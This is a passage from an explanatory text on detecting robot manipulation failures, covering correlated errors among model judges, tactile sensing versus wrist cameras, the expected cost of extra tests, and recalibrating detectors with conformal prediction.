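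Different models given the same images also share errors. Navasardyan and colleagues had their three best camera judges vote on the FailBench attempts. If three judges were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 84% of the time. The vote cost about three times as much as using the best judge alone, but its balanced accuracy across all attempts was 0.78, compared with 0.76 for that judge. All three judges were wrong on 134 attempts, roughly three times as many as independent errors would produce. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored 0.55, below the best single judge's 0.60.

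A different kind of sensor can provide information that another camera can't. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) compared tactile sensors with wrist cameras in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, using the same demonstrations and kind of policy for both. Every version also had two cameras that viewed the workspace from outside the hand. The table shows success rates over 60 attempts.

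| Task | Two cameras | With a wrist camera | With touch | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Insert a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Erase at least half of a marked area on a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch helped more than the wrist camera in all three tasks, although chance could explain the difference for the plug. Using both was not consistently better than using touch alone. The whiteboard results suggest that touch helped with the erasing itself. Once the robot without a wrist camera had picked up the eraser, it erased enough of the board in 43 of 48 attempts with touch and 13 of 23 without it. These results come from one robot and one training run per version, and they measure how well the robot performs a task, not how well it judges the result. Touch could also help a judge, since fingers often block the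 view of the contact.

Touch doesn't always raise the success rate. In *RoboTacDex* (2026), a study of humanoid hands, neither extra cameras nor touch clearly improved performance. Touch did change how a hand failed to unscrew a bottle. It tended to get stuck or fail to adjust its grip, whereas without touch it tended to spin without gripping the cap. Each version had only ten attempts, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

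Even an independent second test is worth running only if it reduces the expected loss by more than the test costs. In the plug example, a missed failure costs 20 and a plug that has passed the pull test has a 0.56% chance of being loose, so the expected loss is about 0.11. A second test that costs 0.3 is therefore not worth running, however accurate it is. It would be worthwhile only if a missed failure cost at least 53.

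### Recalibrating for new objects

A test's pass rates depend on the objects used to measure them. Suppose the robot stays the same, but a new brand of plug has tighter contacts, so 30% of loose plugs pass the same pull test instead of 5%. Confidence that a passing plug is not loose then falls from 99.4% to 96.7%, and the expected loss of testing rises from 0.51 to 0.99. Testing would then have almost no advantage over redoing every plug.

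A change of robot or sensor can have the same effect. Kumar and colleagues set SnapNet's threshold at 0.45 because this gave the best F1 score on recordings from the Franka arm, but the detector missed more snaps on the arm with more friction. A lower threshold might catch some of these but could also produce more false detections. Even replacing a part can cause problems, since Yang and colleagues found that the baseline readings of their low-cost touch pads changed when they fitted new ones.

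Some failure detectors need only successful attempts to set a threshold. With *conformal prediction*, a developer scores known successes and chooses the threshold from those scores. If higher scores are more suspicious, setting the threshold at the highest score from 49 successes keeps the average rate of false rejections at or below 2%. This guarantee holds only if new attempts come from the same conditions as the old ones. Navasardyan and colleagues note that detectors which rely on a policy's internal signals become less accurate with unfamiliar objects, clutter or different lighting. Calibrating on successes alone sets no limit on false acceptances, because it uses no failures.

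To measure false acceptances, someone has to produce failures on purpose. For a new brand of plug, an operator could push 60 plugs in just short of latching and have the robot pull each one. If three stayed in, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 14%. Even at 14%, the expected loss would be about 0.68, so the test would still be worth running if it continued to pass 98% of latched plugs. The operator would need to check the 98% rate on the new brand too, since its latches could be weaker.
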